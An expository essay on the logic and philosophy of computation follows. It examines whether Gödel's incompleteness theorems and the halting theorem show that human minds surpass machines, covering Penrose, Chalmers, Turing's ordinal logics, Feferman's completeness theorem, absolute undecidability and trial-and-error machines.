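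Penrose thinks we recognise a theory as sound by understanding it, which lets us see that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. Feferman replies that there are other ways to become confident that a theory is consistent, such as showing that it is consistent if a theory we have better reason to accept is. He adds that it is highly problematic to assume that the axioms of set theory describe a definite world of sets, an assumption that troubled even Gödel in the 1930s. Penrose answers that such disagreements hardly affect his argument, which needs only statements of the form "this computation never halts".

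Feferman also lists technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For instance, Penrose wrongly took a condition stronger than consistency to be a statement of this never-halting form. He accepted the corrections and changed later printings. Both men agree that the errors leave Penrose's main argument intact. Feferman shares Penrose's conclusion, since he finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he doesn't think Gödel's theorem makes it any more so.

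People might lose confidence at some point in the process of adding consistency statements. A first infinite stage follows all the finite ones and contains everything added so far, another stage follows that, and so on. Turing proved in 1939 that theories extended in this way can together prove every true statement of the form "this computation never halts". But somebody has to choose a correct description of each infinite stage, and no algorithm recognises all the correct descriptions. Nobody has shown that people can always recognise them either.

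### Do we know which program we are?

Step 3 also assumes that we could identify A. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) thinks this is where the argument fails. If some sound formal system F captures our powers of reasoning, Gödel's theorem leads us to expect that we cannot see that F is consistent. This isn't surprising, because F might be as complicated as a brain.

We cannot discover by introspection which formal system F we are. Brain science might tell us, but we would then be relying on observations, and Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove from its own axioms and rules. We could therefore learn from outside evidence that F is consistent without contradicting the theorem.

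Penrose argued that we would recognise the soundness of F because its axioms would be obvious and we could not be relying on rules we find dubious. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes a statement as input and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules could be as complicated as the program. We might use them reliably every day without being able to check them.

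In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded half-seriously from this possibility that psychology as we know it is impossible if we are not Turing machines, and that if we are, there are things about ourselves we cannot know.

Penrose admits that it is logically possible that we rely on a sound algorithm that we could never recognise as sound. He thinks this far-fetched, because the algorithm would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions played no part in how our ancestors evolved. He finds it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational "understanding". But selection could equally have favoured a general ability to reason that is computational, with set theory as a by-product. The evolutionary argument supports Penrose only if one already thinks that general understanding cannot be an algorithm.

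### Minds that make mistakes

The derivation assumes in step 2 that A never makes a mistake, but mathematicians make mistakes. Turing raised this point well before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible. In 1950 he pointed out that people also give wrong answers, so it is unfair to count only the machine's failures.

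Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including every true one. Lucas replied that such a machine would assert anything, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He regarded human inconsistencies as malfunctions. He also considered a machine that rejects the longer of two conflicting proofs, but dismissed it as arbitrary because a rule of inference should not stop being valid whenever its result is inconvenient.

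Penrose replies that mathematical errors are correctable and that his argument concerns what people can understand in principle. He accepts that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. But he then asks how purely computational beings could recognise and approach such an ideal. One possible answer is that they approach it only in part. Mathematicians find many errors, but nobody has shown that they would eventually find every error on every question, and the argument needs the ideal mathematician to do that. (Machines that may make and correct mistakes can also do more than machines that may not.)

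Chalmers supports the computational side, but he does not answer Penrose by appealing to human error, because he thinks that reply concedes too much. If our errors were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, some of our arithmetical ability would depend on our reasoning being unsound, which he finds implausible.

### Penrose's "I am F" argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Penrose considered the central one and says almost all his critics overlooked. It does not require us to examine a program and see that it is sound. In this argument, "I am F" means that the formal system F contains every method of mathematical proof available to humans.

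1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. Since the statement is true by supposition, F′ is sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′, which states that F′ is consistent, is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am F, using my own methods of proof. Anything that I can derive in that way is provable in F′.
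5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this version much better than the earlier ones. He objects to its first step, where I assume that my own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that being certain of this leads to a contradiction even if I am not a computer. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would notice that I believed it and so also believe that G is false, which would make my beliefs inconsistent. So if my beliefs are consistent, I do not believe G, and G is true. But if I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can follow this reasoning and come to believe G, which makes them inconsistent.

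Chalmers concludes that Penrose blames the wrong assumption. Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot be certain of it.

Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if we restrict beliefs to statements of the form "this computation never halts". He imagines a being that asserts all the true statements of this form and no false ones. The being can trust itself without contradiction because it is not a program, so "the being never asserts G" is not a statement about a computation and falls outside the permitted form.

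This shows that a non-computational being could consistently trust itself, but not that we are such beings. The restriction does not protect a program that knows its own text. The statement that the program will never assert a falsehood of this form is itself a statement that a certain computation never halts, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent program of this kind cannot prove it. The argument therefore leaves two options, and logic alone does not decide between them. Either we are not programs, as Penrose concludes, or our certainty that we are sound is misplaced, as Chalmers concludes.

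### Gödel's disjunction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel concluded in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture at Brown University that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely undecidable. An absolutely undecidable problem is one that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle.

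Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, reconstructs the derivation. Suppose that a Turing machine could list all the axioms that are evident to the human mind. Gödel called the theory of everything people can prove from these axioms "subjective mathematics". If its rules of inference are also mechanical and it meets the other conditions of Gödel's second theorem, including consistency, it cannot prove its own consistency. By the results on Hilbert's tenth problem, the statement that the theory is consistent is equivalent to the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solution. The equation therefore has no such solution, but people could never prove this.

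If the mind is a machine of this kind, there are questions it cannot answer. Many mechanists would readily accept that. Gödel preferred the alternative, that the mind surpasses any such machine, because he shared Hilbert's conviction that the human mind can solve every well-posed mathematical problem. He also thought the brain works basically like a digital computer, and so concluded that the mind is more than the brain.

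Sieg points out that these conclusions need additional, controversial assumptions. One is that no problem is absolutely undecidable. Another is that the brain is a Turing machine, although it is doubtful that a brain has a fixed program. Gödel also meant more by "the human mind" than any one person's mind, so it isn't clear why a particular brain should have to account for it. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought it was not even obvious what it would mean for a mind to be a Turing machine.

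Gödel did not claim that his theorem rules out a machine equal to human mathematical intuition. According to Penrose, he allowed that people might even discover one by observation, though they could not prove it sound.

### Ewert's halting detectors

*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, notes that no argument that cognition is uncomputable is generally accepted in the way the proof of the halting theorem is. Some recent writers, such as Winston Ewert (2024), use the theorems differently. In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in *Minding the Brain*, Ewert argues that computers will never match people, even though he believes that human problem-solving is itself an algorithm. He leaves consciousness out of the argument.

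In the Mind Matters podcast interview *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2025), Ewert describes people as "partial halting detectors", who can tell whether some programs halt but not others. Since many intellectual questions are equivalent to halting questions, he treats this ability as a measure of intelligence. His central claim is that only a more powerful detector can produce an accurate one. If so, humans can build only systems weaker than themselves, no AI can build a better AI, and the human mind must come from something greater. To avoid an endless chain of detectors, Ewert concludes that the first one was a non-computational intelligence. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* reports that progress in language models has not changed his view. He expects AI to keep improving without surpassing people.

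His central claim is false if we compare detectors by the questions they answer. Suppose a detector runs any given program for a thousand steps, then outputs "halts" if that program has stopped and "don't know" otherwise. It is easy to make this detector write a copy of itself with the limit raised to a million steps. The copy is just as accurate and answers more questions. Ewert himself says in the interview that one can always extend a detector by adding another pattern to recognise.

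He could reply that the first program already had the copy's power in a hidden form. But if we count everything a detector might eventually build as part of its power, we can't say that a given AI system is weaker than the people who wrote it unless we know what it could build, and we can't learn that from the halting theorem.

### Charlesworth's fallible players

Arthur Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, drops the assumption that the reasoner never errs. He introduces his theorem with a game in which two players, each a person or a program, receive a program that takes no input and try to decide whether it halts. A player wins by being right when the other is wrong, or by giving the right answer with proofs that it is right and that the other player will not give it.

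Let one player be all actual human beings and the other a piece of software, S. Suppose that for every program the humans can prove whether S gives a wrong answer and, if S gives any answer, which one. They can then beat S with a program called CheckMate, which runs S on CheckMate itself and does the opposite of what S answers. If S answers, it is wrong, and the humans can prove this and give the opposite answer. If S never answers, CheckMate runs forever, and the humans can prove this too, so they win in either case. It doesn't matter how many other mistakes either player makes.

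Charlesworth warns that this informal version is not rigorous because it relies on an undefined idea of what humans can correctly prove. Consider the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". If it were false, some human could correctly prove it, so it would be true. It must therefore be true, but we seem to have just proved it, which makes it false. To avoid such paradoxes, his Comprehensibility Theorem requires formal proofs in a specified system, and it applies to any agent, natural or artificial, instead of only to humans. If the agent can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right and wrong, it can also correctly deduce that S lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems.

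So the advantage goes to whichever player understands the other's program, and that player could be a computer. No program can outdo itself, so no program can understand itself in this sense. Charlesworth argues that the same holds for people if we accept a thesis from the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

The condition is also demanding. If S outputs "halts" for every program, then knowing where S is wrong means knowing which programs halt. Humans could meet the condition more easily for a cautious S, such as one that answers only after the program has stopped. Charlesworth says a much weaker condition would be enough.

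### Systems that are accurate and trusted

A theorem by Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California seems at first to favour people. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared at the FORC conference in 2026, consider systems that may answer a question or output "don't know". They define three properties:

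- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, system A always finishes, uses no randomness, and must answer whether a given program always halts. The proof uses a program that calls A to determine whether the program itself always halts. If A outputs "yes", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A therefore cannot output "yes", so the program stops. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A can never confirm it.

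The full proof does not assume that A always finishes. Instead of running A, the program takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. Panigrahy and Sharan have it check the record step by step, which always takes a finite time. If the record ends with A's verdict that P always halts, the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different result. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, this program always halts. But if there were a record of A reaching that verdict, the program, given itself and the record as input, would have to produce an output different from its own output, so no such record can exist.

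The argument also works with time limits, without using programs that run forever. For any number of steps T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and people who trust A can prove this briefly. Yet A must output "don't know" about that program if its own limit is slightly below T steps or lower. The problem also remains when the system need not be perfectly accurate. Suppose a system always finishes, and any probability it gives is off by at most 0.25. It still always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

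The people in these proofs succeed because they are allowed to assume that A is accurate. A can also prove that *if* it is accurate, the program halts. If A is inaccurate and outputs "yes", the program loops forever and the people's proof has a false conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and that their result is more limited than the claims of Lucas and Penrose.

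The advantage comes from not being A, so a second program that takes A's accuracy as an axiom can produce the same short proof. The roles can also be reversed. Suppose a program asks a mathematician who never errs whether it will halt. It loops forever if she says yes, and stops if she says anything else or doesn't answer within a day. The program will halt, but she cannot correctly answer that it will. A computer that assumes she never errs can prove that it halts.

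## The view that the theorem rules out one method, not any one question

An unerring mathematician can't determine whether the program that asks her about itself will halt, but a computer that trusts her can. On the deflationary view of the halting theorem, every method of answering questions similarly misses some question that another method can answer. No machine could then settle everything, but there need not be a question that no machine can answer.

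### Two claims that sound alike

"For every method, there is a question that it misses" is easy to confuse with "there is a question that every method misses", because the main difference is the order of "every" and "there is". But the first kind of claim can be true when the second is false. For every whole number there is a larger one, for example, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

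The halting theorem shows only that every method fails on at least one program. Its proof builds a different program D for each predictor H, not a single program on which all predictors fail.

People misread Gödel's theorem in the same way. Feferman's *Provenly Unprovable* (2006) lists the idea that there are mathematical truths "which can never be proved" among the common misconceptions about it. The columnist Natalie Wolchover gets the order of the quantifiers right in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), writing that for any set of axioms there will be true statements that don't follow from *those* axioms.

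### A single question always has a program

Nobody knows whether a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and halts if it finds one, will ever halt. But a program that answers this question correctly does exist. One program can print "halts" whatever its input, and another can print "runs forever" whatever its input. The search either halts or it doesn't, so one of these two programs gives the right answer, even though we don't know which.

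The same trick works for any finite number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a program that prints the right list answers all ten. Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, because no finite program can contain a separate answer to every question in an infinite class.

This does little to support the view, because a program that always prints "runs forever" gives us no reason to believe its answer, even when the answer is right. Anyone who hopes that machines could settle each question in turn needs the stronger claim that when one method misses a question, we can find another that answers it and that we have good reason to trust.

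### How a stronger theory answers the missed question

We can often settle a question that one method misses. Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, starts with Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. But anyone who has good reason to accept the axioms of PA also has good reason to accept that they are consistent, since true statements cannot contradict each other. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom settles that question, and the same reasoning then provides a new axiom for the stronger theory, as in Lucas's game.

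Mathematicians can also strengthen PA without adding its consistency as an axiom. Second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of whole numbers as well as for whole numbers, proves that PA is consistent. It also proves a statement related to Kruskal's theorem about finite trees, found by the logician Harvey Friedman, that some theories considerably stronger than PA cannot prove. Third-order arithmetic proves still more, and set theory proves more than that. Around 1931 Gödel wrote that his unprovable sentence was "not at all absolutely undecidable", because one can always move to a higher system that decides it.

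Someone who doubts PA might not accept that it is consistent. Koellner's reply to this sceptic works for every halting question. If a program halts, PA can prove that it halts by following the run step by step. So if PA cannot settle whether a program halts, the program never halts. The consistency of PA is a statement that a certain program never halts, so if PA cannot settle it, it is true.

### Turing's ordinal logics

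In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked how far this strengthening can go. If the starting theory is T₀, adding an axiom stating that T₀ is consistent gives T₁, adding one for T₁ gives T₂, and so on. Mathematicians number the stages with *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers past the finite. The first infinite stage, ω, combines all the finite ones, and the next is ω + 1.

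At an infinite stage, somebody has to supply a program that lists the earlier theories, since otherwise the combined theory isn't a formal system. The difficulty is that the next axiom depends on which program is used, because it states that the theory listed by that program is consistent. Two programs might list exactly the same theories and still give different axioms.

Turing proved that such theories can prove every true statement of the form "this computation never halts", and stage ω + 1 is enough if the right program is chosen. His construction, adapted here to Goldbach's conjecture, uses a program that lists theories. Let S be the combination of all the theories on its list, and let S⁺ be S together with the axiom "S is consistent".

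1. Put T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on onto the list, one at a time.
2. Before adding each theory, check whether the next even number is the sum of two primes.
3. If a number ever fails the check, put S⁺ onto the list.

The program has to refer to its own list, but this is allowed, since a program can work with its own text. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, step 3 never happens, and S is simply the combination of all the finite stages. S⁺ can then prove the conjecture:

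1. Suppose that some even number is not the sum of two primes.
2. The program will find that number and put S⁺ onto the list, so S contains the axiom "S is consistent".
3. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So S is inconsistent.
4. But S⁺ has the axiom that S is consistent. So there is no such number.

The proof is suspicious because it is short and doesn't examine a single even number. Turing said his completeness theorem was "of no value". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved. His method could prove it if it was true, but anyone using the method would already have assumed the theorem by accepting the description of the infinite stage. In the Goldbach case, S⁺ is trustworthy only if step 3 never happens, which is what the conjecture implies. If the conjecture is false, S⁺ is inconsistent and proves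 everything.

Turing still thought that the construction clarified how people do mathematics. He divided mathematical reasoning into *intuition*, which makes spontaneous judgements, and *ingenuity*, which arranges propositions so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt. A machine can replace ingenuity by searching through all possible proofs. Before Gödel, some people had hoped that a finite list of rules could replace intuition too. Since it can't, Turing wanted a logic that would show clearly where intuition is used. In an *ordinal logic*, his name for a uniform way of assigning a formal system to each description of an ordinal, intuition is needed only to recognise that a description is correct, and the rest is mechanical.

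### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing's theorem covers statements like Goldbach's conjecture, which a single counterexample would refute, but not the twin prime conjecture, which is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Turing conjectured that stronger axioms would prove every truth of arithmetic. He proposed adding to a theory T, for each statement A, the axiom "if T proves A, then A", rather than the axiom "T is consistent".

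Solomon Feferman refuted this conjecture in 1962 but proved a close variant of it, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) recount in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. Feferman's axioms have the form "for every number x, if the theory T proves A(x), then A(x)". T may prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately without proving that A holds for every number. Turing's axioms let us trust these proofs one at a time, while Feferman's let us conclude that A holds for every number. With Feferman's axioms, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage, provided we describe the stages in the right way.

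The twin prime conjecture shows how the descriptions work in one of the new proofs by Pakhomov and colleagues. For each number N, a search runs upwards from N + 1, looking for a pair of primes that differ by 2, and the numbers it passes before completing a pair form a row. For N = 20, the search passes the numbers from 21 to 30 and completes the pair 29 and 31 when it reaches 31. Each row is written backwards, so the row for 20 is 30, 29, 28 and so on down to 21, and the rows are put one after another.

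If the conjecture is true, every row is finite, and together they form a single sequence with a first item, a second item and so on. If it is false, some row never ends. Written backwards, that row has no first item, so one can keep moving to earlier items forever. Either way, a program can work out which of any two items comes earlier.

We can use the items in this ordering as the stages at which we strengthen PA. The axioms at each stage include the assumption that everything provable at earlier stages is true, and from them we can prove that nobody can move backwards forever from any earlier stage. A theory at the end of the series therefore proves that every row is finite, which means that there are infinitely many twin primes. But the theory proves the twin prime conjecture even if the conjecture is false, in which case the theory is unsound. To know that the theory is sound, we would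 need to know that the stages are properly ordered, which is equivalent to the conjecture itself.

The series of stages can be surprisingly short. Pakhomov and colleagues show that a series with one stage after all the finite ones is enough for any true statement of the same form as the twin prime conjecture. Truths in which "for every" and "there is" alternate more often can need longer series, and the researchers prove exactly how long. They regard the existence of such a limit as essentially a negative result, because it means that the number of stages needed to reach a truth doesn't measure how deep it is. The description of the stages can contain all the difficulty.

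### Why no program can choose the path

By Feferman's theorem, every truth of arithmetic can be proved along some path of extensions. This seems to be all the deflationary view needs, except that someone has to choose the path.

If a program chose the extensions, and chose only sound ones, the program and all the theories it chose would together amount to one sound method. The original limit would then apply, and the method would miss some truth about halting, like the machine in Lucas's game that keeps adding axioms forever. Feferman also proved that there are infinite paths of extensions along which the theories together prove every truth of arithmetic. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), however, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic, and Feferman emphasised that this limits what his results tell us about knowledge.

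The same reasoning limits the deflationary view. Pooling the axioms of two sound theories gives another sound theory, so some program never halts although the pooled theory cannot prove it. Neither original theory can prove it either. The argument also works for a thousand theories, or for an infinite family that a program can list, so for any such family there is a single question that no member can settle.

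We can say that no method answers a particular question only if we exclude methods that are right by luck, such as a program that always prints "runs forever". If a program could list all the theories that anyone could ever have good reason to accept, and all of them were sound, then there would be a halting question that none of them could settle. If no program could list them, this argument fails, though some questions might be unanswerable for another reason.

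### Is any question absolutely undecidable?

A question is absolutely undecidable only if no proof from axioms that could be justified can settle it, even if those axioms go beyond ZFC. Van Atten and Kennedy point out in *Gödel's Modernism* that adding an unsettled statement to ZFC as an axiom, without considering whether it is evident, would miss the point.

They also argue that human reason cannot settle a question that no evident extension of ZFC can settle. A convincing proof starts from evident axioms and proceeds by evident steps, so we could add the axioms and steps of any such proof to ZFC. On their account, looking for new kinds of insight is the same as looking for new axioms.

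Gödel's own opinion changed several times. Around 1940 he thought it very likely that one statement in set theory was absolutely undecidable, and he hoped to prove this. By 1946 he was considering whether there might be no such statements, and after his 1951 Gibbs Lecture he hoped to establish that there are none.

Gödel called this hope "rationalistic optimism", and his reasons for it appear in remarks published by the logician Hao Wang. He argued that if the mind could not decide some questions about whole numbers, human reason would be "utterly irrational by asking questions it cannot answer" while insisting that only reason can answer them. He also pointed to the parts of mathematics that people have developed completely, such as the theory of whole-number equations of the first and second degree in two unknowns. Mathematicians have found beautiful methods that solve every relevant problem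 in these areas. Gödel thought this was so unlikely to happen by chance that one may generalise from a small sample.

Neither argument is strong. Against the charge of irrationality, Wrigley (2019) argues in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory* that if absolutely undecidable truths of arithmetic exist, nobody could ever recognise one, so we would never knowingly ask a question that reason cannot answer. Gödel also appealed to successful theories, but when he made these remarks in 1972, Matiyasevich had already completed the proof that no method solves all whole-number equations. That proof doesn't refute Gödel, since he didn't expect reason to follow a fixed method, but it suggests that low-degree equations in two unknowns are a poor sample of equations in general.

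Wrigley reports another of Gödel's arguments, that a statement expressing a theory's consistency is as evident as the theory's axioms. This is plausible for the step from PA to "PA is consistent". Wrigley thinks it holds only in special cases, and Turing's construction gives a reason to agree. "S is consistent" is evident if we know that the program lists only T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but we might look at the program without knowing this.

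### The continuum hypothesis

The standard candidate for an absolutely undecidable question is the *continuum hypothesis*, or CH, in set theory. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, in the sense that no list contains all the real numbers. CH is the claim that there is no size in between, so that every infinite set of real numbers can be matched one to one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers.

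Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute CH. He defined a restricted universe that contains only the sets definable, stage by stage, from sets already obtained. All the axioms of ZFC hold in this universe, and so does CH. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove CH either. His method, forcing, adds new sets to a universe in a controlled way, and he used it to construct one in which CH is false.

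CH differs from the consistency of PA because learning that ZFC cannot settle CH tells us nothing about whether it is true. It is also unclear whether any higher system settles CH. In 1946 Gödel suggested that large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large sets exist, might decide every question of set theory. In 1961 Dana Scott showed that one of these axioms refutes the statement that Gödel's restricted universe contains all sets, which Gödel had earlier thought absolutely undecidable. But in 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay proved that this axiom cannot settle CH, and their argument extends to all the familiar large cardinal axioms.

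Koellner finds the record on other questions much more encouraging. In 1925 the Russian mathematician Nikolai Luzin asked whether one can always assign a length, in a consistent way, to the sets in a class of fairly simply definable sets of real numbers. He wrote that "one does not know and one will never know". ZFC does not settle the question, but an axiom called projective determinacy implies that the answer is yes. Under this axiom, when two players take turns naming whole numbers in an infinite game, one of them has a winning strategy whenever the set that determines the winner belongs to Luzin's class.

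The axiom isn't obvious, and Koellner's case for it resembles the case for a theory in physics. The axiom extends a pattern that ZFC proves for simpler sets to more complicated ones. Some of its consequences were later proved from ZFC alone, and large cardinal axioms imply it. Gödel had recommended this kind of justification, writing that axioms might be accepted because of their success. Koellner notes that some disagree, holding that mathematicians should be content with what ZFC proves and that beyond it there is no single correct theory.

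There is evidence both for and against CH. The set theorist Hugh Woodin showed that, if certain conjectures are true, every axiom that settles a particular range of questions in a stable way implies that CH is false. In a 2009 postscript, Koellner describes later work by Woodin suggesting that a very attractive axiom might imply that CH is true. Koellner concludes that there is "no solid argument" that any given statement is absolutely undecidable, and not even a clear scenario for how such an argument might go.

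Feferman drew a different conclusion from the same history. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997), posted to a mailing list for logicians, he calls CH "an inherently vague problem". He describes this as a gut feeling based on history and philosophy. The history is the repeated failures to settle CH, together with the theorem of Levy and Solovay, which seems to block a vast number of proposed solutions. His philosophical worry is what CH could be about if it is a definite proposition. The usual answer is a world of sets that exists independently of us, and Feferman did not believe in such a world.

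In *Thoughts on CH 1*, Friedman (2014) says he doesn't disagree with the general thrust of Feferman's view, but that he has no feel for the idea of a "definite mathematical problem" apart from what mathematicians actually do.

If Feferman is right, CH isn't absolutely undecidable in the sense that matters here, because there is no fact about it that we are unable to discover. If he is wrong, mathematicians may yet find an axiom that settles it. Clarke-Doane, in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, raises another difficulty. Anyone who singles out CH needs a sense of "absolutely undecidable" that applies to CH but not to the ordinary axioms of mathematics, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

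Van Atten and Kennedy report that neither CH nor its negation implies any new theorems about whole numbers. Whether a program halts is a question about whole numbers, so adding CH or its negation to ZFC settles no halting question that ZFC does not already settle.

### Why nobody could show that a halting question is absolutely undecidable

For halting questions, we can say something much stronger than that no one has found a convincing example.

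1. Suppose somebody shows that no acceptable reasoning could ever settle whether a certain program p halts.
2. If p halted, following its run to the end would settle the question.
3. So p never halts.
4. But steps 1 to 3 are themselves acceptable reasoning, and they settle the question. This contradicts step 1.

So no such demonstration is possible for any program, or for any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, such as Goldbach's. We can still prove that a *particular* theory cannot settle a halting question. For instance, if ZFC is sound, it cannot settle whether a search for a contradiction in ZFC ever halts. It follows that the search runs forever, which ZFC itself cannot prove.

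The argument is limited because Step 2 allows unlimited time, and a program might halt only after more steps than any physical computer could carry out. Perhaps someone could show that no feasible amount of work would settle whether a particular program halts, and we would still not know whether it does.

The argument also fails for the twin prime conjecture, which nobody could settle just by running a program. A proof that the conjecture is absolutely undecidable would not tell us whether it is true, and so would not defeat itself. Such a proof would still be very hard to find. *Absolute undecidability*, a 2015 posting, explains that the equivalent in set theory would require a robust definition of a reasonable axiom and a proof that no reasonable axiom settles the question. Its author knows of no such definition.

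Finally, the argument shows only that nobody could ever identify an absolutely undecidable halting question, one whose answer we could never find. Such questions may still exist, and the argument doesn't rule out a proof that they do, as long as the proof doesn't identify any of them.

### What would count as evidence

We can show that a question is not absolutely undecidable by finding and justifying an axiom that settles it. Each success, such as the one on Luzin's question, is some evidence that the next candidate will be settled too. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we hear about the questions that people settled and can't tell a question that nobody will ever settle from one that nobody has settled yet.

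Evidence on the other side would have to concern the people or machines that choose the axioms. By the reasoning behind Gödel's disjunction, good evidence that a single program could generate everything they could ever accept, and that all of it is sound, would be good evidence that some questions are absolutely undecidable. Wrigley makes a related argument. To prove every truth of arithmetic by strengthening PA, people would have to be able to recognise correct descriptions of the infinite stages whenever they needed them. He argues that we have no good reason to believe we can do this and every reason to suppose we can't.

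A long record of successful choices would not prove him wrong, since a program with a table of the right answers could make any finite number of correct choices. But his conclusion about people doesn't follow from Feferman's theorem alone. It also depends on a judgement about how far human insight extends, which the halting theorem doesn't settle.

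## Machines that may guess, err or change their minds

The halting theorem rules out a program that always answers, is never wrong, and gives only one answer to each question. Turing pointed out in 1947 that the theorem doesn't restrict a machine that isn't expected to be infallible. Such a machine might revise its answers, skip some questions, or give probabilities instead of a yes or no.

### Changing one's mind

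In 1965 Hilary Putnam and the mathematician E. Mark Gold each published a paper on machines that may change their answers. One such machine, given any program, first outputs "never halts", then runs the program, and switches to "halts" if the program stops. Its last answer is right for every program.

The table shows its answers for three programs. Each program tries whole numbers in order and stops at the first number of a certain kind:

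- Program A starts at 0 and stops at the first n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime.
- Program B starts at 1 and stops at the first number whose square ends in 7.
- Program C starts at 4 and stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes.

| Program | After 1 number | After 40 numbers | After 41 numbers | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never halts | never halts | halts | halts |
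| B | never halts | never halts | never halts | never halts |
| C | never halts | never halts | never halts | nobody knows |

The first 40 values of A's formula, from 41 to 1,601, are all prime, but the next is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. So after 40 numbers the machine gives the same answer for all three programs, although A is about to stop and B never will. We know that B never stops because no digit has a square ending in 7, but the machine doesn't use this argument. Its answer for C may already be right.

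Under Putnam's general definition, reproduced in *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014), a class of questions is a *trial-and-error predicate* if a program can give a series of answers to each question that eventually settles on the right one. According to *Hypercomputation* (2012), he also defined k-trial predicates, which allow at most k changes of answer. The halting problem needs at most one change.

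Ordinary computation often searches for the first item that passes a test, and we can recognise that item when we reach it. *Computing in the Limit* (2013) describes a trial-and-error machine's result as the last of a finite number of guesses. We can't recognise a guess as the last unless we know that no more will follow.

No program can compute, for every program p, a number of steps after which the machine's answer about whether p halts never changes. If one could, we could run p for that many steps and read off the final answer, which would decide halting. For programs of any given length, such a number exists, because one of the programs that halt takes the longest. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, call it the critical time and point out that it is uncomputable.

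A single machine can also keep a list of answers for all programs at once, by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps, and so on. Every entry is eventually right, but at any moment infinitely many are wrong, because infinitely many programs that will halt haven't done so yet. A reader can rely on every "halts", as with a universal machine, but can't tell from the list which "never halts" entries are final.

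Even eventual correctness is impossible for some questions. Trial-and-error machines can answer exactly the classes of questions that a program could decide with the help of a halting predictor. Whether a program halts on *every* input is not among them:

1. Suppose that a program G, given any program q, produces an endless series of guesses about whether q halts on every input, and that the guesses always settle on the right answer.
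2. Write a program D that, on input n, goes through G's guesses about D itself, starting with the nth, and stops when it finds a "no".
3. If the guesses settle on "yes", D finds no "no" when n is large enough, so D runs forever on those inputs. Then "yes" is wrong.
4. If the guesses settle on "no", D finds a "no" whatever n is, so it halts on every input. Then "no" is wrong.

The twin prime conjecture has the same form. If it is true, a machine that answered "infinitely many" at each new pair of twin primes and "finitely many" during each gap would never stop changing its answer.

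Gold also applied the idea to learning. His learner sees the outputs of an unknown function one at a time and guesses a program that computes the function after each one. It succeeds if it settles on a correct program. Gold proved that no algorithm succeeds for every function that a program can compute. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) compares this to finance, where every computable trading method has a market that defeats it. In both cases, as with the halting theorem, each method has its own counterexample.

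*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) proves that learning becomes possible if the functions are restricted to those computable in polynomial time, or if the learner is also told roughly how long the computations take. Time limits help because a learner testing candidate programs might otherwise wait forever for one that never produces an output.

### Answering most cases

A program that may answer "don't know" can avoid all errors by always doing so, but it is more useful if it rarely needs to. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe a method that correctly answers the halting question for a share of Turing machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

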